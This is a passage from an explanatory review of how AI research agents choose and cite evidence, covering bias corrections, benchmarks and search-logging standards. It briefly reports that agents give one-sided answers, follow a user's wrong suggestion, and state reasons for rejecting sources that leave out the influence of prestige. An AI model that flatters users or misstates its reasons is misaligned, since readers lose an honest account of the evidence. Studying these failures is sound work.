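Standards for a balanced set of citations can conflict. Suppose 24 of 40 melatonin trials found a benefit, but the 40 include ten large, well-run trials, of which only three found one. A report that cites ten trials would need six favorable ones to match the whole pool, three to match the well-run trials, or five to give each side equal space. A reader might conclude from the first mix that melatonin probably works, from the second that it probably doesn't, and from the third that the question is unsettled.

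Giving each side equal space suits questions about values, such as whether a city should ban bottled water, but on factual questions it makes a weak position look as well supported as a strong one. Weighting studies by quality is closer to what a reader wants from a medical review, though the judgment of quality can itself be biased. Counting every study in the pool equally avoids this problem but gives a badly run trial as much weight as a good one. A systematic review chooses its studies from the pool and then weights them by quality.

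The published literature may be one-sided, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish negative results. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate, and roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery. In one project, about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated. In preclinical cancer research, scientists reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies. Even an agent that read a representative sample of such a literature would be too optimistic. It could only partly correct for this, for example by searching trial registries for unpublished results.

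### How selective reading shifts the balance

The effect of selective reading is easiest to calculate by comparing the studies an agent reads with all the available studies. If 50 studies support a claim and 50 oppose it, an agent that is twice as likely to read a supporting study as an opposing one will, on average, read two supporting studies for every opposing one.

| | Supporting | Opposing |
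|---|---|---|
| Studies in the pool | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of reading each one | 40% | 20% |
| Studies read, on average | 20 | 10 |
| Weight for each study read (1 ÷ chance) | 2.5 | 5 |
| Weighted total | 50 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the studies the agent reads support the claim, although only half of the studies in the pool do. Reading fewer studies makes a wrong impression more likely. If the agent reads only ten, a majority will support the claim in about 78% of runs, compared with 37% for an agent that picks at random.

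The last two rows of the table show a standard correction called inverse probability weighting. An opposing study had a 20% chance of being in the sample, so each one the agent read represents five in the pool. A supporting study had a 40% chance, so each one represents two and a half. The weighted totals are equal, which restores the true figure of 50%. The correction gives the true figure on average over many runs, but a single run can still differ noticeably from it.

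Stopping early can bias a search even if every choice of study is fair. Suppose an agent picks at random from the same pool and stops as soon as it finds a supporting study, or after two studies. Half the time it reads only one supporting study, so all its evidence is favorable. A quarter of the time it reads one of each, and the other quarter it reads two opposing studies. The average share of supporting evidence is about 63%. Weighting cannot fix this, because it works only if the agent has some chance of continuing whatever it has found, and this agent always stops after a supporting study.

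The method also fails for studies that the agent could never have read. Suppose ten of the 50 opposing studies are behind a paywall. On average the agent reads eight of the other 40, which have a weighted total of 40, so the corrected share of supporting evidence is 50/90, or 56%. Weighting can't fix this because it applies only to studies the agent has read. A reviewer who knows that ten of the 100 studies are out of reach, but doesn't know their results, can conclude only that between 50% and 60% of the pool supports the claim.

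*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compares AI tools with a human review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to western Europe. The tools reached some publishers' articles far more readily than others' and found recent articles more often than older ones. Users could not see these gaps from the tools' output alone. The paper therefore recommends using subscription access, searching publishers' sites and databases directly, and searching separately for older work.

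A reviewer who doesn't know the probabilities can get a similar correction by running the search many times and counting each study once. Ten independent runs by the agent in the table would together find nearly all the supporting studies and about 45 of the 50 opposing ones. Supporting studies would then make up 53% of the combined list instead of 67%. Studies behind the paywall would still be missing.

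### Estimating the balance of the whole pool

Xiao and colleagues turned inverse weighting into a method for auditing research agents, Causal Evidence Selection Correction, or CESS. It uses the few documents an agent read to estimate the average direction of the evidence in the whole pool. The documents have the same scores, from −1 to +1, as in the researchers' tests of result order. For the medical studies in MS2, a score shows only whether the outcome rose or fell, not the size of the effect or whether a rise is good for patients. For PERSPECTRUM, the collection of debatable claims, the score shows whether a document supports or undermines the claim.

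The method has four steps:

1. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool from information such as its text. The average of these predictions, m̄, is a first estimate.
2. During the search, the system records the probability p that the agent would pick each document it read, and the probability s that the search would get as far as that round.
3. For each document read, the researchers calculate how far the prediction was from the true score, and give more weight to errors on documents that the agent was unlikely to read. The average weighted error corrects the first estimate:

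raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

4. The final estimate moves only part of the way from m̄ to the raw estimate, about 55% on MS2.

Here Y is a document's true score, m is its predicted score, N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. If the agent was certain to reach a round and was as likely to pick the document as any other, N × p × s equals 1 and the prediction error counts in full. If the agent was twice as likely to pick it, the error counts half as much.

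Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are bad, provided the recorded probabilities are accurate and every document and round had some chance of being selected. The estimate from a single search may still be far off, because a document that was unlikely to be selected can get a very large weight. The last step reduces this risk by relying partly on the predictions.

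CESS was tested on 200 MS2 questions, with four documents read per search, and on 36 PERSPECTRUM claims with the public agent Open Deep Research. The agent ran three times on each claim with supporting evidence listed first and three times with opposing evidence first, giving 216 runs in 108 pairs. The table compares the estimates with the true average of the pool. The figures for the public agent cover the first two documents it read.

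| Method | MS2: average error | MS2: change when the order is reversed | Public agent: average error | Public agent: change when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Raw estimate | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On MS2, CESS reduced the error by only 9%, and the raw estimate was worse than a simple average of the documents. On the public agent, CESS reduced the error by 60%, but most of that improvement came from predictions made before the agent had read anything, which did almost as well on their own. CESS still misjudged whether the evidence was positive, negative or neutral in 31% of runs, compared with 49% for the simple average.

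The results were weaker in another test on PERSPECTRUM, with up to ten documents per search. CESS had an average error of 0.310, compared with 0.279 for ignoring the search and always guessing the average score from a separate set of questions. CESS also got the direction wrong in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the simple average. However, CESS was more stable. Reversing the order changed its estimate by 0.16 and the simple average by 0.96.

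A method can look stable by staying close to a fixed guess, so the researchers also compared CESS with a simpler method that does this, across 28 combinations of settings. When the two methods were matched on accuracy, CESS depended less on order in ten comparisons, and the other 18 showed no detectable difference. CESS was more accurate in three comparisons and less accurate in ten when the methods were matched on order dependence, so it is hard to say that its weighting generally beats the simpler method.

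CESS also needs information that most reviewers don't have. Someone has to list and score the whole pool beforehand, or at least enough similar documents to train the predictions, and the search has to record each document's probability of being picked. To get these probabilities, the researchers replaced the public agent's search tool with one that picked documents at random. Commercial agents don't publish these probabilities, and many of their choices may leave some documents with no chance of being picked.

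For those cases, CESS reports a range instead of a single figure. In a simulation where agents could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, the range contained the true value all 16,000 times. But by the paper's formula, such a range would be about 1.93 wide on a scale 2 wide, so almost any answer would fall inside it.

### Finding the decision that caused the bias

An agent's evidence may be one-sided because the agent picked favorable documents or stopped too soon. Xiao and colleagues prove that a reviewer cannot determine the cause by comparing the corrected estimates from two versions of the agent.

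Suppose 67% of the studies that one agent reads from the evenly split pool support the claim, compared with 50% for an agent that picks at random. The first agent's choices have shifted the evidence by 17 points. The better a correction works, the more of this difference it removes, and one that works fully will give 50% for both agents because they searched the same pool. A reviewer who used the corrected estimates to measure the effect of the agent's choices would therefore find no difference and wrongly conclude that the choices didn't matter.

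To find the cause, a researcher has to change one decision at a time and compare what the agent reads. Xiao and colleagues did this with 200 MS2 questions and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B. The agent either picked the documents itself or received randomly chosen ones, and it either decided when to stop or always ran for ten rounds. The researchers ran each of the four combinations three times per question and model, for 4,800 runs in total. Agents that could stop early did so after about five rounds.

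The effect of selection is the difference between the agent's picks and random picks when the search length is fixed at ten rounds. The effect of stopping is the difference between stopping early and running all ten rounds when the picks are random. The researchers measured how well each effect repeated across the three runs, on a scale where 1 means the same questions always show the same effect and 0 means the differences between questions are chance. Selection scored 0.68 for both models and stopping scored 0.10.

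An agent's choice of documents therefore tends to shift the evidence in the same direction each time it handles a given question. How stopping the search early affects the evidence on a particular question is mostly chance, so a reviewer can't tell from a few runs whether it biased a report. The paper doesn't give the average size of either effect, so it's unclear how much a typical review would change.

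The experiment was also consistent with the proof. The rank correlation between the difference in corrected estimates and the measured effect of selection was only 0.27 for OLMo and 0.24 for Qwen. When the researchers fixed the later queries so they could not depend on earlier evidence, it fell to about zero.

### Measuring one-sided reports

CESS audits what an agent read, but most readers see only the finished report. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues measured how often such reports present only one side of a debate. They put 168 debate questions from the website ProCon to AI search services and research agents in August 2025. A language model labeled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral on the position the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against that position.

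| Research agent | One-sided answers to debate questions | Statements that none of the listed sources supported |
|---|---|---|
| You.com ARI | 0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% |

GPT-5 Deep Research had by far the best support for its statements, but it still gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions, which checking its citations would not have revealed. You.com's ARI was the only agent that always included both sides, and it listed about 199 sources per answer, far more than any other. The faster AI search services from Bing, You.com, Perplexity and OpenAI gave one-sided answers to 49% to 90% of the questions.

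The wording of the questions probably raised these rates. One question was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, which calls for arguments on one side. GPT-5 Deep Research gave reasons for a ban when asked why we should ban bottled water, and reasons against it when asked why we should not. This is a problem for a user who wants an independent view, and it is consistent with Xiao and Yu's finding that agents often follow a user's wrong suggestion. But the rates don't measure how often agents would give one-sided answers to a neutral question.

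The measure is lenient in one way, because a long report can pass with a single opposing sentence. The researchers had people check the model's judgments of confidence and of whether sources supported a statement, but they report no such check for the labels that determine one-sidedness. The products have also changed since 2025.

Other benchmarks use different references. The Objectivity Score in *Super Research* (2026) compares a report's certainty and balance of arguments with a reference map of the evidence, so a report loses points if it presents a disputed question as settled. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) counts balance as one part of a comprehensiveness score. Gemini's agent scored 3.65 out of 4 on that test, although four-fifths of its answers to debate questions were one-sided on the other test. The two tests used different questions, but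 a broad quality score can easily hide a lack of balance.

| Measure | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|
| One-sidedness, in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | At least one statement for and one against |
| Political balance, in Hagar | Equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning publishers among the first three citations |
| Objectivity Score, in *Super Research* | The balance and uncertainty in a reference map of the evidence |
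| Evidence direction, in Xiao and colleagues | The average direction of all the documents in the pool |

A melatonin report that cited nine favorable trials and one unfavorable trial would pass the one-sidedness test, even if most trials in the pool had found no benefit. For a literature review, the comparison with the pool is the most informative of the four, but also the most work.

### Are human reviewers any less selective?

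An agent that reads selectively may still do better than a person who does the same. *Of mites and men* (2005) examined 70 narrative reviews of ways to protect people with asthma from house dust mites. Of these, 42 cited trials of physical methods, such as mattress covers, and the cited trials had significant results more often than the trials available at the time. The most cited trial had seven patients per group. Of the 70 reviews, 63 recommended physical methods, but a Cochrane systematic review and a very large trial found no effect.

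Researchers also cite positive studies more often than negative ones. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol* reports that positive studies of bisphenol A were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones. If half the studies were positive, they would receive about 60% of the citations. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found a much larger bias. Trials in which a clot-dissolving drug helped stroke patients were cited more than three times as often as neutral trials and nearly ten times as often as negative ones.

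People can be selective about evidence without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems describes how, in talks, they cited three twin studies that agreed with each other and left out a fourth that didn't. This went on for a year or two, even though the researcher had worked with the fourth study's authors and knew its findings.

No published study appears to have compared the one-sidedness of research agents with that of human reviewers on the same questions. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) observes that studies of AI-assisted reviewing compare models and prompts but do not explore in detail how AI changes the content of the reviews. The nearest comparisons count the studies that each found:

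- Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, asked ChatGPT-5 for the same number and type of heart studies as four published systematic reviews had included. The two sets overlapped by 42%. Experts who didn't know where each study came from rated nearly all the shared ones as highly relevant.
- *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* used a question about dental implants. ChatGPT's agent found 11 of the 23 relevant studies that a manual search had identified, in 19 minutes. The two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

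Neither compared the direction of the evidence. An agent that misses half the studies at random will still get the balance of evidence roughly right, while one that misses only a few may get it wrong if those few are all unfavorable.

A test of reasoning provides some indirect evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models a version of a 1960 experiment in which people see three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and try to discover the hidden rule by proposing more. People who got the rule right on their first attempt had proposed 1.79 examples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people who got it wrong. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, much closer to those of the unsuccessful people. Among models that reasoned before answering, asking them to consider opposites or alternatives raised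 the average success rate from 42% to 56%. This is weak evidence about reviews, because the rules and time limits differed between the two experiments and guessing a number rule is very different from searching the literature.

The comparison also depends on which human reviewers the agent would replace. An agent might well be less selective than the experts who wrote the dust mite reviews, but systematic reviewers set a stricter standard because they use a protocol to limit their selectivity. Catalog of Bias' *One-sided reference bias* advises review authors to follow a protocol published in advance.

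The method used on the dust mite reviews could provide the missing comparison. A researcher could take a question for which a systematic review has already listed the trials, and ask an agent and several experts to write reviews of it. The agent would need to run many times, because its results vary so much from run to run. The researcher would then compare the proportion of favorable trials in each reference list with the proportion in the systematic review's list.

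## Fixed document collections and recorded searches

Comparing an agent's references with a systematic review's list of trials shows which trials the agent missed, but not why. The search engine may not have indexed a missed trial on the day of the search, or may have ranked it too low, or the agent may have seen it and ignored it. Distinguishing these cases requires a fixed or recorded search. Researchers can give the agent a fixed collection of documents to search, and a reviewer who searches the live web can record everything the search returns.

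### Scoring a search

A fixed collection is a set of documents that researchers gather once and search with software they run themselves. No page enters, leaves or changes, and the results don't depend on who is searching. People also label the documents that help to answer each question. The evidence pool is therefore known, which it never is on the live web, and researchers can calculate how much of it an agent found. They commonly use three scores:

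- Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the search returned. Reviewers also call it sensitivity.
- Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant.
- nDCG, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, also takes order into account. A relevant document at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, so first place adds 1, second 0.63, third 0.50, fourth 0.43 and fifth 0.39. Researchers divide the total by the highest one that any list could achieve, so a perfect list scores 1.

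Suppose a collection contains four relevant melatonin trials, and a search returns five documents, of which the first, third and fifth are relevant. Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and precision is 3/5, or 0.60. For nDCG, the relevant documents' scores, discounted by rank, add up to 1 + 0.50 + 0.39 = 1.89. A perfect list, with all four trials at the top, would total 2.56, so nDCG is 0.74. If the same three trials came third, fourth and fifth, recall and precision would not change, but nDCG would fall to 0.51.

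### Separating the agent from the search engine

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) provides a fixed document collection for BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for better ones, which left 830 of the 1,266 questions. To make the search harder, the researchers added pages that Google returned for related queries. The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about six relevant to each question.

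The researchers paired each language model with different retrievers, the programs that search the collection. BM25, a classic keyword method, ranks documents by how often they contain the words in the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embed-8B compares embeddings, so it can also find documents that express the same idea in other words. With each retriever, the model received the opening text of the top five documents. The table shows the share of questions that five of the models, all from 2025, answered correctly.

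| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |

GPT-5 gained 14 points when only the retriever changed, and it beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points when both used BM25. A test on the live web could not have separated the retriever's effect from the model's. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live search, but Google searches far more documents and ranks them by its own method, so that score is weak evidence about either effect.

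GPT-5 and o3 answered a fifth or more of the questions without searching, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the questions were in the two models' training data. Part of the models' accuracy may therefore come from memorization.

When the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant documents for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to find them with the better retriever. Most of its failures when searching therefore came from not finding the evidence.

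With labels, researchers can also compare what an agent found with what it cited. Using Qwen3-Embed-8B, Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B each found about half of the relevant documents over a whole run. Opus 4 cited 72% of those it found and gpt-oss-120B cited 56%, even though gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly. From the reference lists alone, a reader would probably have concluded that gpt-oss-120B was worse at searching.

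### Keyword search against language-model retrievers

BM25's results depended on how the researchers had set it up. Long documents match more queries by accident because they contain more words, and BM25 has settings that control how strongly it penalizes length. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that the original settings penalized length too little for web pages averaging about 5,000 words. They tested several alternatives on the same collection, using the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the agent.

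| Retriever | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| BM25, original settings | 25.9% |
| BM25, settings that work well on another collection of long documents | 44.3% |
| BM25, settings tuned on these questions | 50.6% |
| BM25, with the documents split into passages of up to 250 words | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B, whole documents | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B, passages | 41.7% |

With tuned settings, BM25 went from well behind Qwen3-Embed-8B to well ahead of it. The tuned figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the settings on the test questions, but settings borrowed from another collection also put BM25 slightly ahead. They did not rerun GPT-5 with the new settings, so it is unclear how much of its 14-point gain would remain.

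Agents tend to write queries that suit keyword search. One agent looking for a football match searched for `"61,888" football match Stockholm Vienna Prague`, with the attendance in quotation marks. Many embedding models were trained on questions in ordinary sentences. When Meng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the agent's queries as questions, retrievers trained this way improved significantly. Adding a re-ranker, a model that reorders the first results by relevance, raised the small agent's score with BM25 on passages to 68.9%, close to the 70.1% that GPT-5 had achieved with Qwen3-Embed-8B.

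*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on scientific papers, is closer to a literature review. It has 1,200 questions on computer science, natural science, health care and the humanities, and a collection of about 200,000 papers to search. Half of the questions describe a single paper through clues such as its number of authors, a result in one of its figures and the references it shares with another paper. The other half are requests for background literature on a research idea, as someone starting a review might make.

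On questions about a single paper, BM25 beat the language-model retrievers by about 30%. When each search returned five results, the agent, DR Tulu, found the right paper 75.8% of the time with BM25 and 46.9% with the better of the two embedding models. With ten results, the rates were closer, at 81.2% and 63.0%. On requests for background literature, BM25 and the embedding model performed about equally, at 25.5% and 26.0% with five results and 30.7% and 33.0% with ten.

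Those last figures are a form of recall in which the two most relevant papers count double, so even the best combination missed about two-thirds of the literature. This probably overstates the problem, because the researchers defined the relevant papers as a pair of related papers and the references they share. An agent gets no credit for finding any other good paper.

Hu and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in an agent's search for a paper that uses physics-informed heuristics. An embedding model returned papers with "physics-informed" in their titles, and the agent then emphasized the phrase more in its later queries and moved further from the right paper. With BM25, the agent's similar queries didn't drift this way. This is one case, but it matches Xiao and colleagues' finding that the order of early results changes what an agent searches for next.

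The best retriever also depends on the collection. For 86.5% of questions in BrowseComp-Plus, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one document, which suits a retriever that reads only the start of each page. The papers in SAGE are about twice as long, and the evidence is more scattered. A result such as "keyword search is better" therefore holds for a particular collection, agent and configuration, and may not apply to a commercial search API.

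### What a frozen collection leaves out

BrowseComp-Plus and SAGE are tiny compared with the web. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho et al., 2025) offers a free search API over two much larger snapshots, one of about 87 million popular English pages from 2022 and one of more than 180 million pages from late 2024. The API returns stable rankings for repeated queries and supplies the archived text of every page, since a cited page may later change or disappear. When the researchers connected several report-writing systems to the API, the reports scored about as well as those based on commercial search.

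A frozen collection removes the personalization and ranking drift that real reviews encounter. It returns the same papers to a user in Dublin as to one in Boston, and the same papers in March as in September. An agent that scores well on it may still give those two users different evidence when it searches the live web. A test on a frozen collection also cannot detect bias against sources missing from the collection. SAGE includes only open-access papers, so an agent that ignores paywalled papers would lose no points. A snapshot from 2022 contains no later trials or retractions.

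Researchers can roughly test for drift by running the same question on both snapshots in DeepResearchGym. But the older snapshot favors popular pages and the newer one is a broader crawl, so differences between the results would not be due to time alone.

Building a collection also introduces selection effects. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions because they could not download one of the necessary pages, and their pages contain only text. They warn that the collection may favor pages that OpenAI's o3 finds easily, because o3 proposed the first candidates. They also didn't check every document against every question, so some relevant documents have no label. If an agent finds one of these, its measured precision falls when it should rise.

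Relevance labels don't measure balance either, because recall counts a missed favorable trial the same as a missed unfavorable one. To measure neutrality, someone also has to label what each study found, as Xiao and colleagues did for the medical studies in MS2.

### What to record in a live search

A real review has to search the live web or a live database. The reviewer cannot stop the search engine from changing, but they can save what it returned. The table lists what a complete log would contain and which explanations each entry lets a reader test.

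| What to record | What a reader can use it to check |
|---|---|
| The original question and every query exactly as sent, with the date and time | Whether two runs searched for different things, and how much time passed between them |
| The search engine or API and its settings, such as the number of results and any blocked websites | Whether a source was missing because of the engine or a setting |
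| The declared location and the location of the network | Personalization by place |
| The account, saved memories, custom instructions and earlier conversation | Personalization by user |
| The exact model version, temperature and, for a model the reviewer runs, the software that runs it | Whether a change of model looks like ranking drift |
| The full ranked list of results for each query, with snippets | Ranking drift, retrieval nondeterminism, and whether the agent favored the top results |
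| The pages the agent opened, with stored copies | Whether the agent favored certain publishers, and whether a page has changed since |
| The pages the agent rejected, with the reason | Whether unfavorable studies dropped out, and at which step |
| Why the search stopped | Whether the agent judged the evidence sufficient or reached a limit |

If two runs on melatonin disagree, a reader with both logs can look for the earliest entry that differs, because it may have caused the later differences. The agent writes its first query before it sees any results, so a difference there must come from the user's settings, the model or chance, not the search engine. If the queries match but the results don't, the reader can compare the locations and the engine's settings. If these also match, the remaining causes are drift and nondeterminism, which a reader can separate only if the reviewer sent each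 query twice on each date. If the queries and results both match but the agent opened different pages, the model made a different choice.

Some of these entries, such as the software version, are easy to overlook. Meng and colleagues compared their results with two earlier studies that had used the same agent, retriever and documents. The oldest study used version 0.9 of vLLM, a program for running language models, and reported an accuracy of 34.6%. The two newer studies used versions 0.13 and 0.15 and reported 42.2% and 42.1%. No study changed only the vLLM version, so the laboratories may have differed in other ways too. Still, using the same frozen collection was not enough to reproduce the oldest result.

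Why an agent stopped can also change how a reader interprets its result. Meng and colleagues allowed GPT-5.2 up to 100 rounds per question, and it reached the limit on 354 of 830 questions, all of which counted as wrong. Its overall accuracy was 45.1%, which implies about 79% on the questions it finished. The unfinished questions were presumably harder, so neither figure alone describes the model well. Likewise, if an agent reports few unfavorable melatonin trials, a reader needs to know whether it had run out of searches.

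An agent's stated reasons for rejecting a page need checking against the rest of the log, because the experiment by Jinadu and colleagues showed that explanations can leave out the influence of prestige. An agent that says it rejected a trial for its small sample may have accepted a smaller trial from a better-known journal. A reader can detect this only if the log contains both pages.

### Comparing agents on a live engine

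In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) used DiscoBench to test how agents handle ambiguous questions. Every agent searched through Tavily, a commercial search API that can change its ranking method without notice. The researchers recommend running all the agents being compared within a short period, so that each searches nearly the same version of the web. They also recommend saving and releasing the raw search responses where possible, so that others can work from the saved snippets without trying to recreate the web as it was.

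Running the comparison within a short period reduces drift but not nondeterminism, so each agent still needs several runs. The result also applies to only one version of the index. Tao and colleagues say readers should treat a score as an average over many versions, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison on several dates to estimate that average. Repeating it is the best way to find out how well one agent usually does, while a short period is best for deciding which of two agents did better.

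They also argue that their questions remain answerable despite the changes, because each has a fixed answer that many public sources contain. Literature reviews often lack this redundancy, because a trial may be reported in only one paper.

### What reporting standards ask for

*PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), the main standard for reporting searches in systematic reviews, predates research agents. It extends the PRISMA statement with 16 items, chosen from 405 candidates with the help of librarians, editors and other experts. Under the standard, reviewers should name each database and the platform they used to search it, include their search strategies exactly as run, and give the date of the last search and the number of records from each source.

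Reviewers who use web search engines should also declare any steps they took to reduce personalization, such as using a browser's incognito mode, and any limit on the number of results they screened. Incognito mode doesn't hide the searcher's location, so reviewers who use it should still record their location.

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organizations that publish systematic reviews. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it doesn't compromise the review, and they remain responsible for the result. They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgments, including whether a study is eligible. An agent that opens only ten of 40 search results is arguably making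 such judgments, even if its user thinks of it only as a search tool.

In *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025) proposed a more detailed checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. It asks for full prompts, settings such as temperature, and separate counts of the records that AI and people excluded. Despite its name, the checklist is not an official PRISMA standard. In *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026), writing for the group that oversees PRISMA, said the group doesn't endorse it because its developers had not used the required consensus process. The group said in August 2026 that its own guidance on AI tools would soon appear on the PRISMA website.

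The next table compares the three published documents with the log.

| Log entry | PRISMA-S | Joint position statement | PRISMA-trAIce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Exactly as run | Prompts, where practical | Full prompts |
| Date | Last search | Date of use | Not requested |
| Location, account and memory | Only steps against personalization | Not requested | Not requested |
| Model version | Not requested | Requested | Requested |
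| Ranked results | Only the number of records | Outputs, where practical | A description of the output |
| Stored copies of pages | Not requested | Datasets, where practical | Not requested |
| Rejected pages | Covered by the main PRISMA statement | Not requested | Separate counts for AI and people |
| Why the search stopped | Any limit on results screened | Not requested | Not requested |

None of the three calls for reporting the user's location or the contents of the agent's memory, although Chen and Koudas found that location can change an agent's sources a great deal. A reviewer could follow all three and still leave readers unable to tell why their own search returned different trials.

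An exact query and a date almost completely describe a PubMed search, but not a search with an AI tool. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that different people who used the same AI tools got inconsistent results, and warns that they could reach different conclusions. For AI searches, readers therefore need the results as well as the query.

Reviewers often fail to meet even the simpler standard. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* concludes that most reported database searches are probably not replicable, and that replicating one depends largely on how completely the authors described it. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research in which only 64% of reviews with a librarian among the authors had reproducible searches. Software that saves the search log automatically may therefore improve reproducibility more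 than long checklists do.

### Replaying a search and repeating it

A reader can use a log to replay a search or to repeat it. Replaying means reading the saved results, or giving them to a language model, to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence the agent found. Repeating means sending the queries or the original question to the live engine again to check whether the agent would find the same evidence now.

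If an agent read only the ten free melatonin trials out of 40, every replay of its recorded search would use the same one-sided evidence. A reader who ran the search again might find the other 30, but only if their search tool could get past the paywalls.

A repeated search may also return different trials because newer research has appeared. The saved results let the reader tell which of the newly returned trials the earlier search missed and which did not exist at the time.

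Replaying a whole agent run is difficult because the model may write different queries. For example, the saved log may have results for "melatonin insomnia randomized trial" but none for "melatonin sleep onset trial", which the model searches for this time. The researcher can stop the run, return the closest saved results, or return the same documents whatever the query, as Hagar did in the experiments on memory. The last two options keep the run going, but the agent no longer has a normal search engine. An exact replay requires a model that writes the same queries every time, and commercial models often don't, even at temperature zero.

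A reader can avoid this problem by sending the saved queries to the live engine without the agent. If the results match the log, the engine hasn't changed for those queries, and the reader can let the agent run freely to find out how much the model varies.

Recorded searches also save researchers money. Meng and colleagues estimate that running GPT-5.2 on all 830 questions would cost $1,000 to $2,000, which they consider too much for many researchers. They released the complete records of their open agents' runs, so others can study the queries and results without paying to produce them again.

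### Obstacles to keeping and sharing a log

Search providers may restrict how their customers store or republish results. Copyright is also a problem for stored copies, especially of subscription journals. Ning and colleagues can offer their 2022 snapshot only to people who sign a license that limits its use to research. The joint position statement makes authors responsible for checking copyright and licensing. A reviewer who may keep a page but not publish it can release its address, title, date and checksum, a short code computed from the text. Anyone with lawful access to the page could then compute the checksum of their own copy to check whether it is identical.

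Complete logs can also reveal private information, such as details about the user's health that the agent may hold in memory and repeat in its queries. Ning and colleagues don't record people's searches without their consent, which protects users but leaves them to save their own logs. Jaradeh and Auer add that sending patient notes or other sensitive data to an outside company's model may breach data protection law. The easiest solution for a reviewer is to use a fresh account with memory turned off, so there is little to disclose.

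The hardest obstacle is that reviewers can't save what commercial products hide, such as the related searches behind Google's AI Overviews and the encrypted text in Anthropic's search results. Reviewers who need a full log can run an open agent themselves and save every search response, though they may have to accept a weaker model.

Users of a commercial agent can still record the question, the time, the location, the product's version and settings, and whatever queries and results it shows. They should mark missing entries as unavailable instead of leaving them out. PRISMA-S takes the same approach to tools with undisclosed algorithms, such as PubMed's "related articles" feature. Reviewers should report that they used such a tool and which articles they started from, even if nobody can replicate the results exactly.

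## Varying the queries and the search engines

A complete log records only what a search returned. To find out what the search missed, a reviewer has to search again with other queries or another engine and compare the results.

### Changing only the search engine

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, ran one agent on the same 100 questions with each of three search APIs: Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. The agent was GPT-5.4 at temperature zero, with a fixed prompt and a limit of ten rounds. The same program fetched every page the agent opened, so only the search results differed. The questions came from SealQA-Hard, a collection of factual questions for which web results tend to conflict or be unhelpful.

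The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, so the choice of search API seems to have had little effect on the number of correct answers. Selvam and Ghosh also had another language model, Kimi K2.6, judge whether each result the agent saw contained enough information to answer the question. One of the researchers checked 180 of its labels and agreed with 94% of those that were clear.

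| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with supporting evidence in the search results | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with supporting evidence only in an opened page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions with a search result that contradicted the right answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Questions for which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
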